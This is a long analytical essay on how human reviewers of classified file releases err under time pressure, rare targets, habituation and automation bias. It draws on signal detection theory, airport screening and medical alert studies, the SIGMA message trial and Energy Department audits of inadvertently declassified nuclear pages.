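Suppose a reviewer receives 390 files a day and has 390 minutes to review them. She has one minute for each file, but reading a file carefully takes four. She could read a quarter of the files properly and approve the rest unread. If she caught 90 per cent of the bad files among those she read, she would catch 22.5 per cent of all the bad files in the queue.

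Over 250 working days she handles 97,500 files. If 1 in 500 is unfit for release, 195 of them are bad. A reviewer with enough time might catch 90 per cent of these and miss about 20. A reviewer who skims everything might catch 15 per cent and miss about 166. If neither refuses anything harmless, the careful reviewer approves 99.82 per cent of all files and the skimmer 99.97 per cent. A manager comparing those rates would see almost no difference, although the skimmer lets through more than eight times as many bad files.

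Refusal counts differ more, at about 176 for the careful reviewer and 29 for the skimmer. But real reviewers also refuse harmless files. If the skimmer wrongly refused 147 of them during the year, fewer than one a day, the totals would match.

Airport screeners have even less time per item, spending an average of three to five seconds on each X-ray image when many passengers are passing through, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*. A trained screener may recognise a gun by its shape in seconds, but recognising the danger in "at 06:40 this morning" takes thought, so haste probably does more damage when the item is text.

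Long sessions might also make reviewers less careful. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for a decline in the ability to detect targets during a session. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, a paper on radiologists, traces the idea to Second World War radar operators, whose detection declined over 30 minutes. The decline is steeper when items arrive quickly, the work burdens memory and the signals are faint. A busy release queue can have all three features.

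Studies of work closer to release review are more reassuring. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that people reading mammograms mostly got better as they worked through a batch. One likely reason is that a mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants, whereas a radar signal vanishes. Radiologists may also care more about finding disease than volunteers care about finding dots. American airport screeners have been limited to 30 minutes at a time at the X-ray machine, but Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), at Sandia National Laboratories, reported that the origin of this limit was unclear.

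A file in a guard's queue stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, so a long day need not make her careless if she can set her own pace. But she can't set her own pace when she has 390 files to clear.

### Rare mistakes and the threshold for refusing

Suppose a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about every file. Bad files arouse more suspicion on average, but some harmless files look alarming and some bad ones look innocent. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such decisions, distinguishes two reasons she might miss a bad file. Her sensitivity may be low, meaning that she has trouble telling bad files from harmless ones, or her threshold, the level of suspicion at which she refuses a file, may be high. Knowing more about the operation would raise her sensitivity. Raising her threshold only reduces wrongful holds by increasing wrongful releases.

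Let H be the share of bad files she refuses and F the share of harmless files she refuses. Sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Take a reviewer with d′ = 2. If c = 0, she refuses 84 per cent of bad files and 16 per cent of harmless ones. In the invented office, she would catch 164 of the 195 bad files at the price of more than 15,000 wrongful holds. If c = 1, she refuses 50 per cent of bad files and 2.3 per cent of harmless ones, which means catching about 98 bad files and causing about 2,200 wrongful holds.

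Rarity therefore gives a sensible person a reason to raise her threshold. If p is the share of files that are bad, she keeps the total cost of her errors lowest by refusing a file only when her evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bad file as from a harmless one, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a wrongful hold / cost of a wrongful release)

When 1 file in 500 is bad, the first factor, the ratio of good files to bad, is 499. If the two errors are equally serious, this reviewer's best policy catches only about 2 per cent of the bad files. Keeping c at 0 makes sense only if a wrongful release is 499 times as serious as a wrongful hold.

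People raise their thresholds when targets become rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when 50 per cent of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

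Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which 1 to 30 per cent of displays contained a target and searches in which about half did. On average, the threshold was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95 per cent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Caruso and colleagues could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, and small studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that some weaker results were not published. In most of the studies, targets appeared 2 to 5 per cent of the time. Few studies tested rates below 1 per cent, although the rate in a release queue may well be that low.

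The leading explanation adds a second threshold, for how long a person keeps looking before giving up. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong all week may stop reading halfway down the page. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in 10 or 50 per cent of searches and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. This is compatible with the threshold result, because someone whose attention has wandered will tend to answer "nothing there" whatever is on the screen. That lowers both H and F, which the formula registers partly as a higher threshold.

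Training does not remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in people who had just learned to search luggage. The closest parallel to a working reviewer is an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), reported in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer. According to a summary, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, they missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic but only 12 per cent of the same cancers in the session.

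These were experts doing their real job, with patients' lives at stake, so the result is good evidence that rarity affects accountable professionals. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the session differed from the clinic in other ways. For example, a radiologist's false alarm in the session would not lead to a woman being called back for further tests.

Rarity may matter less for mistakes that are easy to see. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, rarity did not increase misses even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. A reviewer might therefore keep noticing a leftover "SECRET" heading long after she has stopped noticing sentences like the one about 06:40.

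Particular kinds of mistake can also be rare even when mistakes in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A reviewer who catches wrong markings every week could still miss the one file a year in which a seemingly harmless detail reveals a source.

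The main doubt about applying these studies to guards is that, in many of them, a computer told people after every answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more in studies that gave this feedback. They warn that such experiments may overstate the effect for workplaces where people seldom learn the right answer, as is the case at a guard.

In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested the effect of feedback. They asked 25 novices and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, to pick out abnormal blood cells. The share of abnormal cells began at 50 per cent and dropped to 20 per cent without warning. With feedback, both groups raised their thresholds for calling a cell abnormal after the drop, though the professionals raised theirs by less. Without feedback, neither group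 changed its threshold reliably.

But the professionals who began without feedback had a high threshold from the start. Lyu and colleagues suggest that they may have brought it from laboratories where abnormal cells are rare. A guard reviewer also knows from experience that most files are harmless, so she could have a high threshold even if no one ever told her whether her decisions were right.

Without feedback, rarity can even make people stricter. Lyu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people judged whether research proposals were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people began to judge ambiguous ones unethical. Whether a sentence is sensitive is often a similar question of degree, so reviewers who see few bad files might start to hold back harmless ones. We can't tell from the laboratory evidence which tendency would be stronger in a real office.

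### Seeing the same request again and again

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they meet repeatedly. Computer security warnings produce it quickly. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* reviews research on these warnings and covers one experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three showings. A shorter look can be enough for someone who has read the message twice and knows what it contains, but there is a risk that they will give the same two-second look to a warning whose contents have changed.

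Habituation also appears in brain activity. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) used magnetic resonance imaging to study how the brain's response weakens when a warning reappears. The review describes an earlier imaging experiment in which activity in the brain's visual areas dropped markedly at only the second showing. This suggests that people partly stop processing a familiar warning before they make any decision to ignore it.

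Warnings still have some effect, however. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* reports that a fraud warning made people respond more slowly in mobile payment experiments, which suggests that it interrupted their routine.

Habituation applies most directly to the parts of a release that look the same each time, such as the approval box and the statement that the reviewer has checked the file. The files vary, which should help keep the reviewer's attention. A daily status report in a fixed layout is an exception, since each day's copy looks almost the same as the last.

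Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations, but they can usually override the warnings. Doctors become less responsive to these warnings over time, which researchers call alert fatigue. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, cites records from two large academic medical centres, where doctors overrode 83.3 per cent of drug allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6 per cent in 2013. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.4 million alerts in two Saudi hospitals. Staff there overrode 95 per cent of them, and gave no reason for 37.7 per cent.

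People seem to accept alerts less often as the number of alerts rises. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which doctors' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30 per cent with each additional alert during a patient's visit.

A high override rate, like a high approval rate, does not by itself show careless checking. Most of the alerts may deserve to be overridden, for example because the patient has taken the drug safely for years. The Saudi study therefore had a sample of 307 alerts assessed individually. Alerts about drug allergies were among those that staff most often overrode wrongly, and the possible harm ranged from hives to anaphylactic shock. Many of the warnings that doctors ignored could not have prevented serious injury, but some could have.

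*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones. A guard could create the same habit if its keyword filter flagged hundreds of harmless files a day for a person to clear. However, hospital alerts interrupt a doctor who is trying to treat a patient, whereas checking files may be a release reviewer's whole job. The comparison is closer for an analyst who approves releases between other tasks, or for a person who must answer an AI agent's permission prompts while working.

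### Trust in an earlier check

Software filters have usually passed a file before it reaches the reviewer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. A reviewer who skims the flood paragraph because no filter flagged it risks an omission error.

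*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the clearest experiment, which concerns commission errors. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on a standard scale. Each image came with a rating supposedly suggested by a new AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Experience of the radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
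|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, but even they rated fewer than half the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with more than four in five when it was right. The same people rated images with right and wrong suggestions, so differences between individuals cannot explain the drop.

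The experiment probably overstates how much a guard's filter would influence a reviewer. The radiologists received a specific answer for each image, while a filter reports only that it found nothing forbidden. A reviewer who understands this limit knows that the filter has not checked the meaning of the text. However, the radiologists came to trust the suggestions after only ten correct ones. In the invented office, 499 of every 500 files that pass the filters are harmless, so the reviewer sees the filters appear to be right far more often.

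Other medical studies found smaller effects. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites one in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for a computer's wrong one in 6 per cent of cases. *Black Box Warning* describes another in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automatic heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Some of their patients received drugs they did not need as a result. The size of the effect varies with the task and the system, so none of these percentages predicts the error rate at a guard.

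Automation bias also grows with the load on the reviewer. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workload, complex tasks and limited time among the conditions that make it more likely. An office is most tempted to add another filter under these same conditions, and that filter may give a hurried reviewer one more reason to assume that the file is safe.

### What reviewers gain and lose by being careful

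A reviewer soon hears complaints about a wrongful hold but may never learn of a wrongful release. Airport screeners are in a similar position. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that real threats occur too rarely to give screeners much feedback on their performance.

The formula for β shows how much this could change a reviewer's behaviour even if she is never tired. Suppose a wrongful release does 499 times as much damage as a wrongful hold. The best threshold for the government is then c = 0, at which a reviewer with d′ = 2 catches 84 per cent of bad files. But suppose her superiors learn of only one wrongful release in ten, while they learn of every wrongful hold. If she cares only about the errors they discover, her β is 10 instead of 1, and at the threshold that is best for her she catches only about 44 per cent of bad files.

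Most reviewers presumably also care about the secrets they protect, so this overstates the problem. But complaints could influence even a conscientious reviewer. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who get feedback try to balance their misses and false alarms. When targets become rare, most of the errors they hear about are false alarms, so they report fewer targets. A guard reviewer likewise hears about her wrongful holds, which are false alarms, but almost never about her wrongful releases. If she honestly tried to correct the errors she hears about, she would approve more files.

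Changing the rewards can help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets carried unequal rewards than when all carried the same one. But when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger influence. The title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* states a similar finding for people's own motivation. An office could explain to its reviewers what a leak would do to the people in the aircraft, but it should not expect this to cancel the effect of seeing 499 harmless files for every bad one.

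Being watched may also make people more careful. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, volunteers missed fewer targets when a camera was recording them. Each display contained only six items, and it is unclear whether the benefit would hold in longer searches or after months of recording.

Formal responsibility alone appears to give weaker protection. The doctors who overrode 95 per cent of their alerts were responsible for their patients, and the software recorded what they did. Cleared reviewers can lose their careers or face prosecution over a leak, which is a stronger threat than most doctors face over a single alert. But that threat can deter careless approval only as far as reviewers expect someone to discover it, and the transfer log does not show which approvals were careless.

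Experience helps more consistently, although the gains vary. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* examined 102,887 alerts in an emergency department. Doctors still in training overrode 64 per cent of them and senior faculty 56 per cent, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for the type of patient and alert. They did not check which overrides were mistakes, so the lower rate might reflect caution as much as skill. The blood-cell professionals raised their thresholds when feedback showed that abnormal cells had become rare, whether they examined more than 1,000 samples a year or fewer than 500. Experience may make a reviewer better at recognising a dangerous sentence without making her less likely to assume that the next file is harmless.

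The emergency doctors also overrode a smaller share of alerts for the sickest patients (57 per cent) than for the least ill (69 per cent). They could see who was in danger, but a reviewer checking a paragraph about a flooded road usually has no such cue, because the file does not mention the crew her mistake would harm.

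## What is known about reviewers of classified documents

Two American records concern work closer to a guard reviewer's than reading mammograms or screening luggage. In the late 1970s the armed forces tried out SIGMA, the message system that asked users to confirm transfers to a lower level, at a headquarters in Hawaii and interviewed its users. The interviews recorded what they thought of the confirmations but not how often they got them wrong. From the late 1990s the US Department of Energy searched millions of pages that other departments had already declassified and counted the nuclear secrets it found. These were wrong decisions, but the department had not watched anyone make them. Neither record concerns guard reviewers, so applying the results to them requires some inference.

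### SIGMA's users at Pacific Command

*Military Message Experiment* (Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff, 1982) describes a trial of SIGMA, a system for reading, filing and sending military messages. The trial grew out of two crises of the late 1960s, involving the American ships USS Liberty and USS Pueblo, which got worse because critical messages took too long to arrive. Staff in the operations directorate of Pacific Command used SIGMA from May 1977 to September 1979, eventually on 25 terminals. One aim was to find out how security rules would affect users of such a system.

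In interviews at the end of the experiment, few users understood the security rules or why they had to press a function key to confirm each transfer to a lower level. Many thought the confirmation keys were an unnecessary bother. Wilson and colleagues gave three reasons. SIGMA started late, so the people originally trained had moved to other posts, and their successors' training emphasized security less. The users worked in a controlled Top Secret area, where they thought less about security than people who routinely open safes and deal with colleagues who have no clearance. They also trusted computers completely to control classified material, although security tests on other systems had almost always shown such trust to be unwarranted.

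An office with a guard could easily have the same problems, because military staff change posts every few years, reviewers of secret files work in secure rooms, and the software filters give reviewers a reason to trust the computer.

The interviews show poor understanding, which differs from careless approval because a user who doesn't know why a key exists might still notice a request that makes no sense. Landwehr made the stronger claim that most users confirmed every operation without thinking. He worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, which helped to write the final report, so he was well placed to know. But he made the claim in one sentence of an appendix covering some thirty systems, gave no data for it, and warned readers that parts of his survey were personal conclusions. The final report's chapter on security gives no count of confirmations, refusals or mistakes either. The evidence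 that SIGMA's users rubber-stamped their confirmations is therefore one informed observer's claim, with indirect support from the interviews.

Figures on SIGMA use suggest how the habit could have formed. Between February and September 1979, requests to display a file made up 16 per cent of all instructions, and message releases 0.4 per cent. Wilson and colleagues describe a user who asks for the file of waiting messages and has to confirm the request before the system retrieves the file. If all requests to display a file needed confirmation, users confirmed about forty of these harmless requests for every message they released.

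Users complained less about reviewing text, and only a few objected to it. When they took text out of a message to downgrade it, they had to verify that it contained nothing above the new level. This took longer than pressing a key, but its purpose was easier to see, because the text was on the screen and the user had chosen to lower its classification. People may accept a slow check more readily than a quick one if they understand why the slow one is needed. However, nobody tested whether users read the text carefully, and some may not have complained because they only skimmed it.

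The officer who released outgoing messages at Pacific Command, usually the director of operations or his deputy, had the job there most like a guard reviewer's. Mislabelled information could leave SIGMA only in an outgoing message, so Wilson and colleagues counted release among the system's final security checks. They also described it as fairly routine. The releaser might read the message for his own information, but he generally made no changes, and in SIGMA he then released it with a single key.

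Other officers had already approved or corrected the message by then, so the releaser may have had good reason to leave it alone. But those officers were responsible for making sure that the message was accurate and expressed an agreed position. An officer checking the number of ships in a message may not check its classification. If the releaser assumed that his colleagues had dealt with security, and they assumed that he would, they could all miss a wrong label. Wilson and colleagues did not report that this happened.

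Releasers also had little to examine in much of the traffic. In an intensive two-week period of the trial, 79 per cent of the messages staff created on SIGMA only forwarded a message they had received to a new address.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that the security controls were tolerable and did not make SIGMA less useful or convenient. This is little evidence of whether the controls worked, because users find a confirmation least troublesome when they give it no thought. However, they argued that having to press the keys limited how much a malicious program could downgrade, even when users did not understand the keys.

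The experiment also helped lead the Naval Research Laboratory to define security in terms of what a message system does instead of how its operating system works, according to a retrospective by Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean. They published the resulting rules in 1984, with an informal version that users could understand. The informal version addressed the confusion the interviews had revealed, but a user who understands a rule can still stop paying attention to it.

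### Nuclear secrets on the open shelves

In 1995 an executive order told American agencies to declassify historically valuable records more than 25 years old, unless the contents qualified for an exemption. Some of these records contained nuclear information, which has separate legal protection. Restricted Data covers subjects such as the design of nuclear weapons. Formerly Restricted Data mainly covers their military use, including where the armed forces store them, and is still classified despite its name.

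Congress later required the Energy Secretary to report any inadvertent release of such data to the House and Senate armed services committees and the president's national security adviser. The Department of Energy therefore examined records already open to the public at the National Archives and counted a page as an error if it contained either kind of nuclear data. The table gives the results from fourteen of the department's reports, with the rate calculated from the other figures.

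| Report | Pages examined | Documents with nuclear data | Pages of nuclear data | Pages of nuclear data per million examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd report, December 1999 | 52 million | 25 | about 40 | 0.8 |
| 3rd report, May 2001 | 100 million | 288 | 840 | 8.4 |
| 4th report, August 2001 | 28 million | 20 | 60 | 2.1 |
| 5th report, November 2001 | 2 million | 175 | 318 | 159 |
| 7th report | 2 million | 47 | 94 | 47 |
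| 8th report | 1.5 million | 166 | 422 | 281 |
| 9th report | 1.5 million | 189 | 336 | 224 |
| 10th report | 860,000 | 90 | 261 | 303 |
| 12th report | 1.28 million | 489 | 574 | 448 |
| 13th report | 1.27 million | 109 | 175 | 138 |
| 15th report, October 2004 | 1.36 million | 315 | 584 | 429 |
| 20th report | 299,860 | 24 | 47 | 157 |
| 21st report (microfilm) | 2,591,400 | 9 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 25th report | 4,031,160 | 515 | 1,193 | 296 |

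The three earliest reports in the table cover 180 million pages, of which about one in 190,000 contained nuclear data. The later reports, excluding the microfilm, cover about 16 million pages, of which about one in 4,000 did, a rate nearly fifty times as high.

In its November 2001 report, the Energy Department had examined one-fourteenth as many pages as in its August report but found five times as many pages of nuclear data. The department had probably begun to look more closely, since the original reviewers are unlikely to have become so much worse between the two reports.

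If each of these two reports covered three months' work by 100 people (an invented number), with 65 working days and 390 minutes of reading a day, each person would have had about five seconds per page for the August report and 76 seconds for the November one. Five seconds is enough to read a heading or spot a stamp, but not to follow a technical paragraph. The department may also have moved on to collections that were more likely to contain nuclear data, which would raise the rate even if people read at the same speed. No single figure in the table is the error rate of declassification reviewers in general.

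The counts are also likely to be too low. Mistakes on one page in 4,000 are much rarer than the targets in most laboratory studies of rare targets, so the people searching for them presumably missed some, though they had the advantage of knowing that mistakes existed and which kind they had to find.

#### What the original reviewers missed

Government Executive's *Energy Department reports on releases of nuclear information* (2002) describes a review of two million pages in which the Energy Department found documents that the State and Defense departments had inadvertently declassified between 1995 and 1998. The department reported the findings to Congress in November 2001. The documents dated from the early 1950s to the mid-1970s. Some concerned the design of nuclear weapons or the Navy's nuclear propulsion systems, and others gave the locations of nuclear weapons depots from decades earlier.

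A page about an old depot counts the same in the table as a page about weapons design, although the harm from releasing them could be very different.

The sensitive pages could also be hard to find within a document. The 166 documents in the Department of Energy's eighth report had 10,568 pages, of which 422 contained nuclear data. The average document had about 64 pages, including two or three that should have kept it off the open shelves. A reviewer who read the first ten pages and judged the rest by them could easily have missed those two or three.

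But a reviewer could also have read all 64 pages and missed it. A State Department official who knows diplomacy well may not recognise that a phrase in an old cable reveals something about a warhead. In signal detection theory, this is a failure of sensitivity, which more time or caution would only partly correct. Some of the pages may also have gone unread, if officials declassified whole boxes or series after looking at a sample. The department's counts fit all of these explanations, so they are evidence that review fails but only weak evidence that it fails through habit.

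Examining only the released pages does not measure the detection rate, which is the share of sensitive pages that reviewers catch. Suppose one group reviews a million pages, of which 2,500 contain nuclear data, and catches 2,250 of them. It releases the other 250, and its detection rate is 90 per cent. A second group reviews a million pages, of which only 300 contain nuclear data, and catches 50. It also releases 250, but its detection rate is 17 per cent. The error rate among released pages is almost the same for both groups. To tell them apart, an auditor would also need to know how many pages each group had correctly withheld.

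Even a partial count like the Energy Department's would be better for a guard than a log of approvals. The department could make its count because the National Archives had kept the released pages and a specialist later read them. An office could do the same for its guard if it archived every file that went to the low side.

### When refusal becomes the habit

The Energy Department was looking for documents that reviewers had wrongly released, so its counts don't include those they had wrongly withheld. If a reviewer had withheld a harmless memorandum about a trade visit, it would not have been on the shelves the department searched.

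Reviewers can refuse a release with as little thought as they can approve one. Suppose a reviewer sees the word "nuclear" on page 3 of a 64-page document and withholds the whole document without checking whether the passage is still sensitive. She has examined the document no more carefully than a colleague who releases it after reading only the title.

The consequences of each error probably influence which habit a reviewer develops. A guard reviewer is more likely to hear about her wrongful holds than her wrongful releases, but in an archive the opposite can be true. Once Congress required reports on inadvertent releases, a reviewer who missed a paragraph about a weapon could expect two committees, and perhaps the press, to learn of the mistake. Wrongly withholding a memorandum may draw no complaint, because historians may not know it exists.

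The formula for the reviewer's threshold shows how large this effect could be. The reviewer with d′ = 2 described earlier refuses 84 per cent of the bad items and 16 per cent of the harmless ones when her threshold correctly balances the harms of the two errors. If she hears about every wrongful release but only one wrongful hold in ten, and cares only about the errors she hears of, her β falls from 1 to 0.1 and her best threshold falls to about −1.15. She then refuses 98 per cent of the bad items, but also 56 per cent of the harmless ones.

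These percentages are only illustrations, and the laboratory evidence on rare targets does not settle whether real reviewers would become stricter or more lenient.

The effort each answer requires also matters. SIGMA's designers considered giving every new message the highest classification until its author had finished it and chosen the right one. But the security rules required a person to review any text before its classification was lowered, which took time, so the designers made users choose a level before they began to write.

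According to Wilson and colleagues, none of the users found this a problem, but anyone who had guessed too high had to use the slow downgrading procedure to correct it. A busy officer could save time by leaving the message overclassified, though Wilson and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. The confirmation keys created the opposite incentive, because agreeing was the quickest way to get on with the work.

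One preliminary design for the experiment allowed no downgrading, so a user could not automatically reply to a message at a lower level than the original. Users said in early discussions that this was unacceptable, and the designers changed the rules. The designers heard the objection because the people whose replies would be blocked took part in those discussions. People outside an archive or on the far side of a guard may not know that a reviewer has refused them anything.

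A reviewer who lacks knowledge can lean towards either releasing or withholding a document. The State Department official who does not understand the phrase about the warhead may release the cable if his office has thousands of boxes to clear before a deadline. After a report to Congress has included a colleague's mistake, he may withhold anything that mentions a missile. He understands the cable equally poorly in both cases, so a rise in refusals after a leak would not by itself show that he had begun to read more carefully.

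## Second reviewers, planted tests and smaller queues

The most familiar remedy for a careless or ill-informed reviewer is to add a second reviewer. An office can also test its reviewers, limit their pace or send them fewer files. Hardly anyone has published results from trying these remedies on guard reviewers, so the evidence comes mostly from hospitals, airports and archives.

### What a second reviewer adds

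The value of a second reviewer depends on whether both people miss the same files. Suppose each misses a share q of the bad files. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a share q². But a file that looks innocent to one reviewer will often look innocent to the other. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both people always miss the same files. Score each reviewer 1 for a bad file she misses and 0 for one she catches. Each score has an average of q and a variance of q(1 − q), so the covariance of the two scores is r·q(1 − q), and the share of bad files that both miss is

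q² + r·q(1 − q)

With q = 0.4, two reviewers both miss 16 per cent of bad files at r = 0, 28 per cent at r = 0.5 and 40 per cent at r = 1. In the invented office, where 195 bad files arrive in a year, one such reviewer would let 78 through. Adding a second would reduce that to 31 at r = 0 and 55 at r = 0.5, but would make no difference at r = 1.

How strongly two reviewers' errors correlate depends largely on what each reviewer knows. Two security officers who have never heard of the aircraft will both approve "at 06:40 this morning", however carefully they read. A security officer paired with someone from the operation would do better, because each knows things the other does not.

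In a randomised trial published in 2018, Douglass and colleagues had nurses prepare drugs in a simulation that contained deliberate errors. Only 9 per cent of nurses checking alone and 33 per cent of pairs noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, while 54 per cent of nurses checking alone and all of the pairs noticed a wrong vial. The trial was small, but the difference between the two errors makes sense, because anyone who reads the label can spot a wrong vial, while noticing a wrong dose takes some thought. A reviewer can likewise spot a leftover "SECRET" heading just by reading, but would probably have to think to catch the time of the flight.

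The formula treats q as fixed, but a reviewer who knows that a colleague will check the same file has less reason to check it thoroughly herself. Psychologists call the resulting loss of effort social loafing. In Cymek's 2018 experiment, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people supervising an automated system checked it less when they believed a second person was checking it too. If the presence of a colleague raised q from 0.4 to 0.55, and r were 0.5, 43 per cent of bad files would get past both reviewers, compared with 40 per cent for one reviewer who knew she was alone.

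A guard can reduce this effect by sending a random sample of files to a second reviewer without telling the first reviewer which ones. It should also hide the first reviewer's decision until the second has made hers, so that she can't copy it.

Separate decisions also let the office estimate how many bad files it is missing. Suppose one reviewer catches 30 bad files, the other catches 24, and 18 files are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 18 of the 24 that her colleague found, or 75 per cent. If her 30 are also 75 per cent of the total, there were 40 bad files. The two caught 36 between them, so about four got through. This estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same files, because those files are on neither list.

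A second reviewer is also expensive, and an office short of time could use her better. In the invented office, one reviewer can read only a quarter of the files properly, so she catches 22.5 per cent of the bad ones. If two people both review everything, they catch about 40 per cent, provided each chooses her quarter at random. If they split the queue instead, each can read half of her files properly, and together they catch 45 per cent. Double review therefore makes more sense when reviewers have time to read but lack knowledge.

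Adding a second reviewer also increases wrongful holds if either reviewer can stop a file. If each refuses 2 per cent of harmless files and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will refuse almost 4 per cent.

### Testing reviewers with planted files

An office can measure the detection rate directly by planting files that it knows are unfit for release. Someone who knows the operation writes a bad file, and the guard puts it in the queue with no visible mark and keeps its hash on a private list. The guard records a catch if the reviewer refuses the file and a miss if she approves it. If she approves it, the guard also recognises the hash and blocks the file from leaving.

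In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the basic principles of planted tests to earlier work on radar operators and industrial inspectors, which Broadbent discussed in 1964. Airports now use such tests in a system called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the object was a planted picture. If it was, she examines the bag again without the picture; otherwise, staff search the bag.

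In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of these tests at a European airport, covering 1,199,838 planted images and 728 screeners. The system added an image of a threat to 2.9 per cent of bags. To check whether the scores were valid, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the same screeners.

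Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more of the real items. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the planted images. But the screeners caught only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. The scores were therefore useful for comparing screeners but overstated how many real threats the screeners would find.

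One reason may be that some planted images are obvious fakes. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which screeners at an international airport judged about a third of the images unrealistic. The average score also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced only about a tenth or more of them each year.

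#### How many tests an office needs

Suppose an office plants 20 bad files and a reviewer catches 12. Her measured detection rate is 60 per cent, but she could have been lucky or unlucky with so few files. For a measured rate p from n tests, a standard 95 per cent interval (Wilson's) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted files, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 39 to 78 per cent, so the reviewer might be missing most bad files or fewer than a quarter of them. Catching 60 of 100 would narrow the interval to between 50 and 69 per cent.

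Comparing reviewers with one another also takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 per cent of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. That is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted their data well, multiplying the number of tests by k changes a reliability of R to kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes nearly four times as many tests. In the last half-year of the study, when most scores were high and the screeners were harder to tell apart, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images per screener, more than any of them had seen.

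Frequent testing also changes what it measures, because every planted file makes bad files less rare. At the airport's rate, the invented office would plant about 11 files a day, and the share of bad files in the queue would rise from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 34. That should help the reviewer, since people miss more when targets are rare, which is partly why airports use planted images. But her score would then measure how well she does when she meets a bad file about every half-hour. If the office tested her heavily for a month and then stopped, she would probably do worse than that score.

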